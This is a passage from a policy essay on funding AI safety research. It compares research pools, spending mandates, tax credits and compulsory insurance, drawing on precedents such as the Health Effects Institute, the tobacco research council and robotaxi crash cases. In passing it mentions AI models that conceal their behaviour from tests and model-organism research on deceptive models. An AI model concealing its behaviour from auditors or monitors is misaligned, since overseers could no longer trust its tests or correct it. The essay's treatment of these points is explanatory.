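The companies' model is FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by their fees. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the companies plan to do without government oversight and have not said what enforcement powers their authority would have. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies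 have discussed creating their own standards body*). The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Giving smaller developers and customers a say in the standards would weaken that charge.

If the authority launches, a legislature or the authority's members could give it a research budget. The authority would know which tests fail and which incidents nobody can explain, and researchers could use that information. But a separate board should choose the projects, because some of the most useful research would examine whether the authority's own standards work.

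### Would the AI Assessment Fund suit research?

Koivula and Tlaie designed their AI Assessment Fund to pay for independent testing. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie took the idea from an older pool. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

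Assessors' independence from developers matters more than the exact percentage paid into the fund. An assessor who depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook faults. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They propose having a non-profit run the fund, rotating assessors after a set period and giving them a protected way to report interference.

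The essay suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cites Meridian's independent management of that fund as a precedent. Meridian had announced its closure a month before the essay appeared. Because an independent administrator can close, a fund's rules should name a successor in advance, and the payers should not control that successor.

The contribution formula would also work for research. Five developers paying $10m to $50m each would raise $50m to $250m a year, at least several times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. Letting the fund choose who does the work would protect researchers as well as assessors. But testing and research should have separate budgets, because an assessment holding up a product launch will seem more urgent than a three-year study. If five developers paid a total of $100m a year into a common fund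 and each released four models a year, assessments at $4m each would take $80m and leave $20m for research. If each developer released a fifth model, assessments would take the whole $100m.

Rotation also suits testing better than research. A new assessor can repeat a standard test, but a research team that has spent two years learning how a hospital's triage tool fails would lose much of that knowledge if it had to move on. A research fund should rotate its board members and reviewers but let good research teams stay.

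Capital spending is also a risky base for long projects because it could fall quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%. Chen also suspects that large safety donors such as Jaan Tallinn, who contributed to the AI Safety Fund, have much of their wealth tied to AI. A pool that combined company money with these donors' gifts could lose both at once.

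A modest reserve would let a pool finish the projects it has already funded if its income fell sharply. Suppose the pool receives $20m a year and awards $20m in new three-year grants each year, paid in equal annual instalments. At the end of each year, it owes $13.3m for the next year and $6.7m for the year after. If its income then fell by 80%, to $4m a year, and it made no new grants, it would be $12m short over those two years. A reserve of about seven months of its original income would cover the gap.

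### Two payers with opposing interests

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has dealt with awkward findings for longer than any AI fund. Founded in Boston in 1980, it studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers agreed to split its core budget roughly equally. The manufacturers needed credible research because a 1977 law required them to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks. Neither side was likely to trust research funded only by the other.

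The first chairman of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered dismissed. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies. Another, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work and publishes its comments beside the results. Separating the two roles helps because people who have picked a project and defended it for three years may be slow to see its faults. HEI publishes results whether or not they are welcome, and it does not recommend policies.

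The Health Effects Institute (HEI) faced its hardest test after two American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The government cited the studies when it tightened pollution limits in 1997, and industry groups demanded the data, which included confidential medical information. Harvard, which had run one of the studies, asked HEI to arrange an independent check. The new team got access to the original records under confidentiality rules and reported in 2000. In the Harvard study, the death rate had been 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, and the new team recalculated the difference as 28%. The result supported rules that would cost carmakers money, but they continued to fund HEI.

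An AI research pool could let a trusted outside team examine developers' logs and hospitals' records that nobody can publish. Joint funding works best when the payers want different things, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the carmakers it regulated did. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may be a weaker counterweight to them. The British package that gave the AI Security Institute £120m, for example, also promised to help domestic AI firms grow. Hospitals, banks and insurers lose money when an AI tool fails, so they might balance developers better than a government could.

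### A surcharge that competition wore away

The Gas Research Institute, founded in 1976, shows what a compulsory pool can achieve. Interstate pipeline companies collected a surcharge, at one stage a cent or two per thousand cubic feet, on the gas they carried. A federal regulator approved the institute's research plan and budget each year, so customers and state officials could object before the institute spent the money. By the early 1990s its budget was roughly $200m a year. The institute helped pay for an early horizontal well in the Barnett Shale in Texas, where drillers later worked out how to extract gas cheaply from rock the industry had once ignored.

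The surcharge depended on pipelines facing little competition. Once the government opened the gas market, pipelines had to compete for customers, and large buyers objected to paying for research that also helped their rivals. A pipeline that added the surcharge risked losing business to one that did not. Under a 1998 settlement, the regulator phased out the surcharge by 2004. By then the institute had merged with another research organisation, and voluntary payments replaced only part of the lost money.

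The institute worked openly, but its payers could weaken it without corrupting it, simply by ending their payments. A compulsory AI pool would face similar pressure if it charged only domestic developers, or if it charged developers that sell access to their models but not those that release them for anyone to download. Funders of AI research could copy the length of the phase-out, which lasted about six years and left enough time to finish most projects.

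### How the tobacco industry used a research council

In January 1954, soon after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to fund research into smoking and health, with advice from scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The body they created, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists roughly $300m over four decades, and many of them did respectable work.

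The council resembled a well-run pool in that a board of outside scientists reviewed its ordinary grants, but much of the money went to general questions about the biology of cancer and other diseases. Even excellent studies of those questions might not show whether cigarettes killed people. The council also paid for "special projects" that the board did not review and that the industry's lawyers helped to choose, often with lawsuits in mind.

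Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to smoke under a contract with the Council for Tobacco Research, later said that the council's representatives had pressed him not to call the resulting growths cancer and had threatened his funding. Tobacco companies cited the council's work as evidence that it was still unclear whether smoking caused cancer. The council closed as part of the tobacco settlements of the late 1990s. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had used it in a long campaign to deceive the public.

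### Spotting capture in an AI pool

Capture happens when a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it depends on. The tobacco case is frightening partly because peer review did not prevent capture. Reviewers can judge whether a study is sound, but they seldom ask which studies are missing.

One way to check a pool's independence is to count the projects whose results could harm a funder's business. In a pool for hospital AI, a study comparing the error rates of named triage tools could lose a developer customers, while a study of how neural networks store information could not. Both may deserve money, but if only two of 40 projects are of the first kind, the board should have to explain why. It should also publish the titles of rejected proposals, where applicants agree, so that outsiders can see any pattern in what it refuses.

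Special projects are easier to prevent. The fund should put every contribution through the same selection process, including earmarked gifts and donated computing. A company that wants a study done its own way can pay for it under its own name.

The fund should also ask each applicant to state in advance what result would lead a hospital or developer to change its behaviour. That makes it harder to respond to a clear finding by calling for more research. A regulator should keep its power to act while studies are under way, so that companies gain nothing by prolonging them. This matters for AI because companies have a motive to treat a new institution as if it solved the problem. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made much the same complaint about the planned Standards Authority.

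The first result that funders dislike will test these rules better than any audit of the pool's constitution. HEI published a finding that hurt half of its funders and kept their support. The AI Safety Fund would face a harder test if one of its grantees found a serious fault in a model from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, because those four companies founded the Forum, which manages the grant. Before that happens, the Forum could hand the remaining money to an outside administrator again.

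## Required spending, tax credits and compulsory insurance

A government can get companies to fund research themselves, rather than taking their money through levies and pooled funds for someone else to spend. It can require them to spend a set amount, cut their taxes when they spend more, or make them buy insurance from an insurer that has its own reasons to fund research.

### A share of the budget or of the compute

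The best-known proposal for a required budget share came in 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and others called for a third of AI research spending. A mandate can also reserve a minimum share of compute, a version associated with the AI Futures Project.

A budget share can pay for anything that research needs, including people to collect patient records, but companies can overstate their spending. For example, a developer whose safety team uses chips that cost $100m to run could book them at the $300m it would charge an outside customer, and so meet a $300m requirement for $100m. Hours of chip use are harder to overstate, but a compute share doesn't cover research that mostly needs people, and it hardly applies to a hospital or bank that rents its models.

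Requiring deployers to fund research can also waste money. Ten banks that must each spend $2m on credit-model research may pay for ten copies of the same $2m study. The law could let companies pay into a pooled fund instead. Small companies without researchers would probably have to do this anyway.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version for AI systems that do AI research. If that work passes a danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from it into either making automated research safer or serving customers and building new applications. A company that chose the second option would slow down a risky activity without funding any safety research, so this is not quite a research mandate.

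### What became of OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made its compute pledge in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has since said that it promised the compute to AI safety in general, not to that team.

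OpenAI's shortfall is hard to measure. Quartz noted that, according to one of Fortune's sources, the company never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year, safety would get 20 units a year under the first reading and 5 under the second.

The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had at the time. If OpenAI's total compute then grew as fast as in Gan's model, 5 units would have been 1.25% of the total a year later. So the reported 1–2% might satisfy the most lenient reading of the promise, although people who heard "20%" in 2023 would have expected far more. The growth rate is an assumption, and only OpenAI has the real figures.

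A legal mandate could avoid this argument by requiring that alignment research receive, for example, 10% of all the chip-hours a developer uses each quarter. A shortfall would then show up within months. An auditor would need access to the records; otherwise the public would again have to rely on former employees talking to journalists.

### How capability research becomes safety research

Even when the required percentage is clear, a company can change what it counts as safety spending. For example, a developer that spends $10bn a year on research, including $300m on alignment, would need $1bn to meet a 10% safety requirement. It could get there without funding any new projects by reclassifying $500m of work on making its chatbot more helpful and $200m of routine monitoring.

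Some of this would be honest, because training a model on human feedback, the most common topic in companies' safety papers, can make it both safer and more useful. A rule that excluded all commercially useful work would therefore leave out some good safety research, but if all such work qualified, most of the money would go to product development.

Monitoring is another large category. OpenAI's new system for watching its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a similar system covered half of a developer's compute, it would use about 9% of the total, including the compute added for monitoring. That would almost meet a 10% mandate without any research. Monitoring is valuable, but a law that aims to fund research should set a separate requirement for monitoring.

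| What a company might do | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Count work that mainly improves a product | The purpose and target scores that the team wrote down before it started |
| Count routine tests before a launch | Whether the project produced a new method or only applied an old one |
| Charge its safety team a high price for chips | Chip-hours in the computer logs, and what the chips cost to run |
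| Give safety researchers old or idle chips | Which machines ran the work, and when |
| Count staff who spend little time on safety | Interviews and work records for a random sample |

An auditor can establish which projects used a company's chips and staff much more reliably than why the company wanted the results. The law could count half the cost of borderline projects as alignment spending. Companies would still argue over how projects are classified, but they would gain less by winning.

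Auditing also doesn't ensure that the money reaches neglected topics. A developer could obey the mandate honestly and put all the extra money into the four topics that already dominate company research. The law could require developers to spend part of the total through an outside fund, or on topics that a public body lists as neglected.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in September 2026, appears to rely on self-policing rather than mandatory research. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

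In December the companies accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

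A company could do all of this without funding any research, because none of the five dated commitments includes paying for it. Its auditor might confirm that it runs every test it promised, even if the tests are poor at detecting a model that conceals its behaviour.

The accord could still make a later mandate easier to enforce, because auditors who already have access to a developer's records could check its research spending at little extra cost. When the companies signed, the White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding version would need a separate clause about research.

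### A 25% tax credit

A tax credit rewards companies for research instead of ordering them to do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind the proposed 25% credit for AI security research, cites OpenAI's broken pledge as a reason to change companies' incentives. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, which has $1bn of pre-tax income and spends $40m on qualifying research. Its credit would be $10m.

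Haykel describes the $10m as income that Matrix would not pay tax on. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that exemption would save Matrix $2.1m, whereas a true tax credit would take the full $10m off its tax bill. The exemption would therefore cover about 5% of the research cost, compared with 25% for a credit, and would probably change few decisions.

Developers that make no profit have no tax bill to reduce. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, meaning the government would pay them the money, or that they could sell it to a profitable company. Without one of these options, the credit would favour Google over younger rivals that are still losing money.

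To qualify, a developer would have to publish its findings, except those that pose a security risk, and keep a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The duty to publish is the best part of the proposal because it lets other companies, hospitals and banks use private research, and a spending mandate should include the same duty.

The list of qualifying work is less convincing. Its eight areas include alignment and security, but also data privacy, governance and "human-AI collaboration". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* defines human-AI collaboration as research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which could describe much of the design work on any chatbot. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it, so Congress would at least have a chance to narrow the list.

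*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes using the tax system more widely. Companies would get a credit for safety research and could deduct the cost of safety work on better terms than the cost of making models more powerful. Buyers would get a credit for AI products that had passed a safety certification, much as some governments subsidise efficient appliances. Developers of unsafe systems would pay tax surcharges or repay earlier tax breaks.

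The buyers' credit could also encourage companies to adopt existing safety methods. A clinic choosing between two triage tools would have a financial reason to pick the certified one. Hospitals that pay no income tax would need a grant instead. To guard against "safety-washing", in which companies present ordinary work as safety work, Arbel would have the tax authority demand detailed documentation. The US tax authority has experience judging whether a project is research, but not whether it makes an AI system safer.

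### Paying for research that would have happened anyway

A credit also pays companies for research they had already planned. If Matrix gets the full $10m, how much extra research the public gets for it depends on what Matrix would have spent without the credit.

| Spending without the credit | New research | New research per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $20m | $2.00 |
| $30m | $10m | $1.00 |
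| $36m | $4m | $0.40 |
| $40m | None | None |

The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on ordinary research tax credits in 2000 and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to a dollar of extra research. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI safety research, and there is reason to expect a worse result. Companies already have an incentive to claim other business costs as research. With a safety credit, they would also have an incentive to claim other AI research as safety research, which is easier because the same people and computers often do both.

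ARI tries to prevent waste by requiring a developer to spend more than it did in the previous year. This works badly if the credit applies to all of the developer's spending, as it does in the Matrix example. A developer that raised its spending from $38m to $40m would receive $10m for $2m of new research. If the credit covered only the increase, the developer would receive $0.5m.

The rule also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spent a steady $40m a year would get nothing after its first increase. One that alternated between $20m and $60m would spend the same on average and collect $15m every second year. Measuring the increase from the highest earlier year would remove this reward.

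Even a well-designed tax credit leaves the choice of topic to the company. A 25% credit may lead a developer to fund a project that almost pays for itself. It won't get a potentially embarrassing study funded, because the developer would still pay 75% of the cost and risk the embarrassment.

### When an insurer would pay for research

Insurers sometimes fund safety research because it reduces the claims they pay. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers might do the same for AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not finance the study.

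Insurers' willingness to fund research depends largely on how many of them share the market. Suppose the $10m research project that would save each of ten firms $3m instead saved that money for the firms' insurers, through lower claims. An insurer that covers two of the firms would save only $6m and refuse to pay for the project, while one that covers all ten would save $30m and be willing to pay. Competition further weakens the incentive to pay, because a rival that spent nothing on the research can offer the safer firms a lower premium.

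An industry mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. If all the leading developers belonged to one, they would in effect share a research programme, and they would keep any savings on claims. According to the study, most of the best-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involved mutuals. An insurer owned by investors can also work if it specialises. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants.

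Developers are unlikely to set up a mutual voluntarily, so a government would have to make catastrophe cover compulsory. The study compares two designs.

| | Mandate likely to achieve little | Mandate likely to fund research |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Which harms | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
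| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for the named catastrophes |
| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

An insurer can handle small, frequent accidents by waiting for claims and adjusting its prices. It can't do that with a catastrophe that might bankrupt it, so it has to study the danger in advance. Without the ban on subsidiaries, Google or Microsoft could insure itself through a company it owns, which would have no more reason than its parent to fund research that helps competitors.

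The cover would be expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with at most 0.5% for a typical policy against cyberattacks. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500m. The government could respond by encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer and threatening to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the developers don't. If five developers each paid the mutual $150m a year and it spent 5% of the total on research, the research budget would be $37.5m a year, more than the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

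An insurer would choose different projects than a scientific board would. According to the study, it would probably support ways of controlling AI agents that nobody can fully trust, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability. It would not support speculative work on new kinds of AI, because that work does not affect the claims its current customers might cause.

The liability rules could also discourage research. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the usual practice in its industry. A mutual that funded a better method might raise that standard and expose members that were slow to adopt it to liability. Under strict liability, members pay for the harm whatever the standard was, so the mutual gains by preventing it. Even then, an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents, as some cyber insurers have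 done.

### Making rivals liable for each other

Shared liability might lead developers to insure together without a mandate. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if one leading developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from factors such as its compute and AI revenue.

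Suppose a developer causes $100bn of damage but can pay only $40bn, leaving four others to cover the remaining $60bn. If their shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the company with the largest share would pay $24bn. At a 1% chance of such a disaster each year, that company's expected cost would be $240m a year. A safety method that halved the chance would be worth $120m a year to that company alone, even if it never used the method itself.

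Friedman argues that it would therefore be in every firm's interest to develop and share alignment tools. This is convincing for sharing an existing tool, because giving it away costs little and lowers the giver's own exposure. It is less convincing for paying to develop a new one, because although the four companies would together save $300m a year, each would still prefer the other three to pay.

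A formula based on compute and revenue also gives careful companies no discount. And companies would pay only after a disaster, which may be too remote a prospect to influence a startup competing for customers. Trout's insurance study cites a precedent in nuclear power. From 1975, American plant operators had to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, but they formed neither a mutual insurer nor an effective safety body until after Three Mile Island. Companies would find compulsory annual premiums harder to ignore.

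### A government indemnity priced by survey

Some disasters would cost more than all AI companies together could pay. For these, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory government indemnity, which is a promise to cover the losses in exchange for a fee. Developers would pay the fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. Nobody could collect on the policy after human extinction, so for that risk the fee is in effect a tax on developers for creating it.

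The fee should equal the expected damage. A developer would pay $100m for a run with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1tn of damage. A government agency would estimate the damage and take the probability from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers.

Developers have a reason to give low answers. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each person answers and also predicts how everyone else will answer. It pays people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 20% of the group to rate a danger as high and 30% actually do, those who chose "high" earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more widespread than others do, so they normally have the best chance of a bonus if they give their real opinion.

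Developers could still collude to understate the risk. To prevent this, Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But a developer might then exaggerate the danger of its competitors' models to raise their costs, and the bonus for honesty would have to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of doing so.

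Even if the survey collects honest opinions, they may be inaccurate. If experts' estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the fee for the same training run could be anywhere between $10m and $1bn. Trout's later study of how insurers had priced other catastrophes found that they did fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures during COVID-19. It is hard to name an institution that did better, which is a good reason to spend part of the fees on looking for new dangers.

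A rough price may still be useful if it rises with the danger. Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and did not reward careful operation. A fee based only on compute would have the same flaw, so the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions as well as the size of its model.

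### Matching what companies give

Trout would return some of the fees to developers as research money, using a matching rule called quadratic financing. Companies give to whichever safety projects they like, and the government tops up each project according to

total = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If five firms give $1m each, the square root of each contribution is 1,000, the sum is 5,000 and the total is $25m.

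| Contributions | Total for the project | Added by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms give $1m each | $25m | $20m |
| Two firms give $2.5m each | $10m | $5m |
| One firm gives $4m and another $1m | $9m | $4m |
| One firm gives $5m | $5m | Nothing |

The rule favours projects that many companies value, the ones free riding harms most. To raise the $10m in the ten-firm problem, each firm needs to give only $100,000, and the government adds $9m. A firm that drops out saves $100,000 but reduces the total by $1.9m, which could stop the project and cost the firm its $3m saving.

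The formula uses square roots because, in theory, they lead to the right amount of research. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots of all the contributions and *c* one firm's contribution. An extra dollar from that firm raises the project's budget by *S*/√*c* dollars, so the firm keeps giving until the last dollar of the budget is worth √*c*/*S* dollars to it. These amounts add up to 1 across all the firms, so the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to them as a group, and a larger or smaller project would be worse for them. This calculation counts only the benefit to the contributors, but the indemnity fee helps include outsiders, because a developer that pays for the danger it poses to them also gains by reducing it.

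Companies could exploit the rule easily. By splitting a $5m contribution equally among five subsidiaries, a developer could raise a project's total funding from $5m to $25m. Companies could also trade small contributions to each other's projects. If one firm has given $1m to a project, a friendly rival can add $10,000 and bring in $200,000 of public money. The fund would have to treat a group of linked companies as one contributor, cap the match for each project and look for pairs of firms that regularly support each other.

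The match also grows quickly with the number of contributors. If 100 hospitals each gave $10,000 to a study of triage tools, the formula would turn their $1m into $100m, five times the best yearly budget in the earlier hospital example. A scheme for a whole sector would need a fixed pot of matching money, divided among projects in proportion to what the formula would give them. The companies' incentives would then be slightly off, but the government would know how much it was going to spend.

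Letting companies decide which projects get the match is a harder problem. Trout expects the fees to guide them towards useful work, since research that reduces a danger also reduces the fee. But research that discovers a danger would raise the fee, so developers would have good reason to underfund projects like model organisms, which show how a model could become deceptive. An independent board should therefore control part of the money.

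### Comparing the three approaches

A spending mandate produces research the fastest of the three, because developers already employ people who can do it. Compulsory insurance takes longer to set up, but insurers have their own reason to reject product work relabelled as alignment research, since it won't reduce their claims. Companies are least likely to oppose a tax credit, but it is also the most likely to pay them for work they were already doing.

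| | Spending mandate | Tax credit | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed once the law passes | Months for developers, longer for deployers without researchers | About a year, as companies plan around their tax returns | Probably several years, because a new insurer has to be set up |
| Cost to the state | Audits only | A quarter of qualifying spending at ARI's rate, including work already planned | Low for a mutual; potentially enormous under a government indemnity |
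| Ease of gaming | Easy, by relabelling research or overpricing chips | Easy, by relabelling research or moving it between years | Harder, but companies can seek exclusions, insure themselves or collude over matching funds |
| Effect on general research | Large if companies must publish, but they choose the topics | Modest, with published results but the same choice of topics | Good for testing and control if one insurer covers all the leading developers; little for speculative work |

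## Schemes for road transport, health care and finance

The best choice among a levy, a pooled fund and a mandate depends on who controls the AI in an industry and how its failures are discovered. A few companies run driverless taxis, and the largest trains its own software. Thousands of hospitals buy AI tools from outside developers, while banks build some systems and rent others. The schemes below are for the United States, where most of the necessary figures are public. Each starts with a small charge of one cent per driverless mile, 25 cents per insured person, or one dollar per million dollars of bank assets.

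### Driverless taxis on the road

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It publishes data for five areas, where its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that these cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than people driving on similar streets, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million of the earlier miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026).

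Many of the failures on record happened in situations that most human drivers handle easily. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice in one day, because they had driven into closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the fault with closed freeway lanes.

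The school-bus violations are more worrying because Waymo thought it had fixed the problem. Its cars had been passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company finished installing a software fix in November 2025. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most incidents had happened after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district alone recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing.

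These failures suggest several questions for sector research. One is how to check, before an update reaches thousands of cars, that it fixes a fault without causing another. Another is how a car should recognise someone with authority to override the normal rules, such as a police officer or road worker.

A third is what happens when many cars need help at once. Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That averages about 73 requests an hour, but a power cut could produce several hundred within minutes. KQED reports that Waymo's service stopped during San Francisco's power outages in December and caused a "traffic meltdown" on the Fourth of July.

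### What the Uber and Cruise crashes changed

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

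Uber stopped testing for nine months. When it resumed, it put two employees in each car and left the factory-fitted emergency braking on. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit. NHTSA did not require companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death.

The Cruise case was partly a failure of honesty. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

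California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine on top of a $1.5m penalty from NHTSA and $112,500 to a state regulator. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10bn on it.

The two crashes changed how companies test and report, but none of Cruise's fines paid for research into what a car should do after it hits someone. Uber and General Motors stopped developing robotaxis within three years of their crashes, so a research levy that began after the harm and applied only to robotaxi operators would have missed them both. This is a good reason to collect the money while a company is still in the business.

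### Eighteen years of research on detecting drunk drivers

Since 2008, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and a coalition of carmakers have been jointly developing sensors that measure a driver's blood alcohol from breath or touch, without the driver having to do anything. The programme is an example of how government and industry can work together on safety research, though it does not cover AI alignment.

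Carmakers had paid $14.9m of the $70.2m spent by the end of the 2022 fiscal year, or 21%, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, a 2023 report to Congress. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving now puts the total at over $100m in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026). NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) estimates that deaths in crashes caused by drunk drivers cost society about $165bn in 2023 alone. The 18 years of research have cost only about 0.06% of that amount.

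In 2023 NHTSA expected the design for a mass-produced breath sensor by 2024. By February 2026 no passive sensor was in production, and error rates near the legal limit were still too high. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, so a sensor that was right 99.9% of the time would still be wrong on about 227 million of them. (NHTSA's own figure is lower, at "millions to tens of millions".)

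Congress had ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring this kind of technology in new cars, but NHTSA has not issued one. A mandate to install a safety technology is of little use without enough research funding to develop it by the deadline.

Another weakness is who owns the results. Public money covered nearly four-fifths of the cost up to 2022, but the carmakers' coalition owns all the work product and decides which companies qualify to use it, according to the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety's *Commercial Availability of DADSS Technology*. A robotaxi research fund should publish its results and test methods so that new operators can use them without a rival's permission.

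NHTSA also does its own research on driverless cars, including projects on simulation, on sensors that deteriorate with age, and on independent recorders that would check a car's own record of its trip (NHTSA, 2026). Its study of AI techniques and how to validate them was still at an introductory stage. Companies do most of the other research internally.

### One cent a mile

Local politicians have proposed taxing robotaxis, though mostly for purposes other than alignment research. A bill introduced in Washington, DC in May 2026 would have charged operators 15 cents a mile and reserved the money for public transport and for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, according to LegiPlex's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026).

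The robotaxi industry objected to the tax, and business and community groups proposed a fee per trip instead, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A revised bill in November cut the charge to 7.5 cents. After running costs, half the money would have gone to public transport and the rest to retraining drivers and improving services for disabled people (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). None of it would have gone to safety research. A council committee rejected the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

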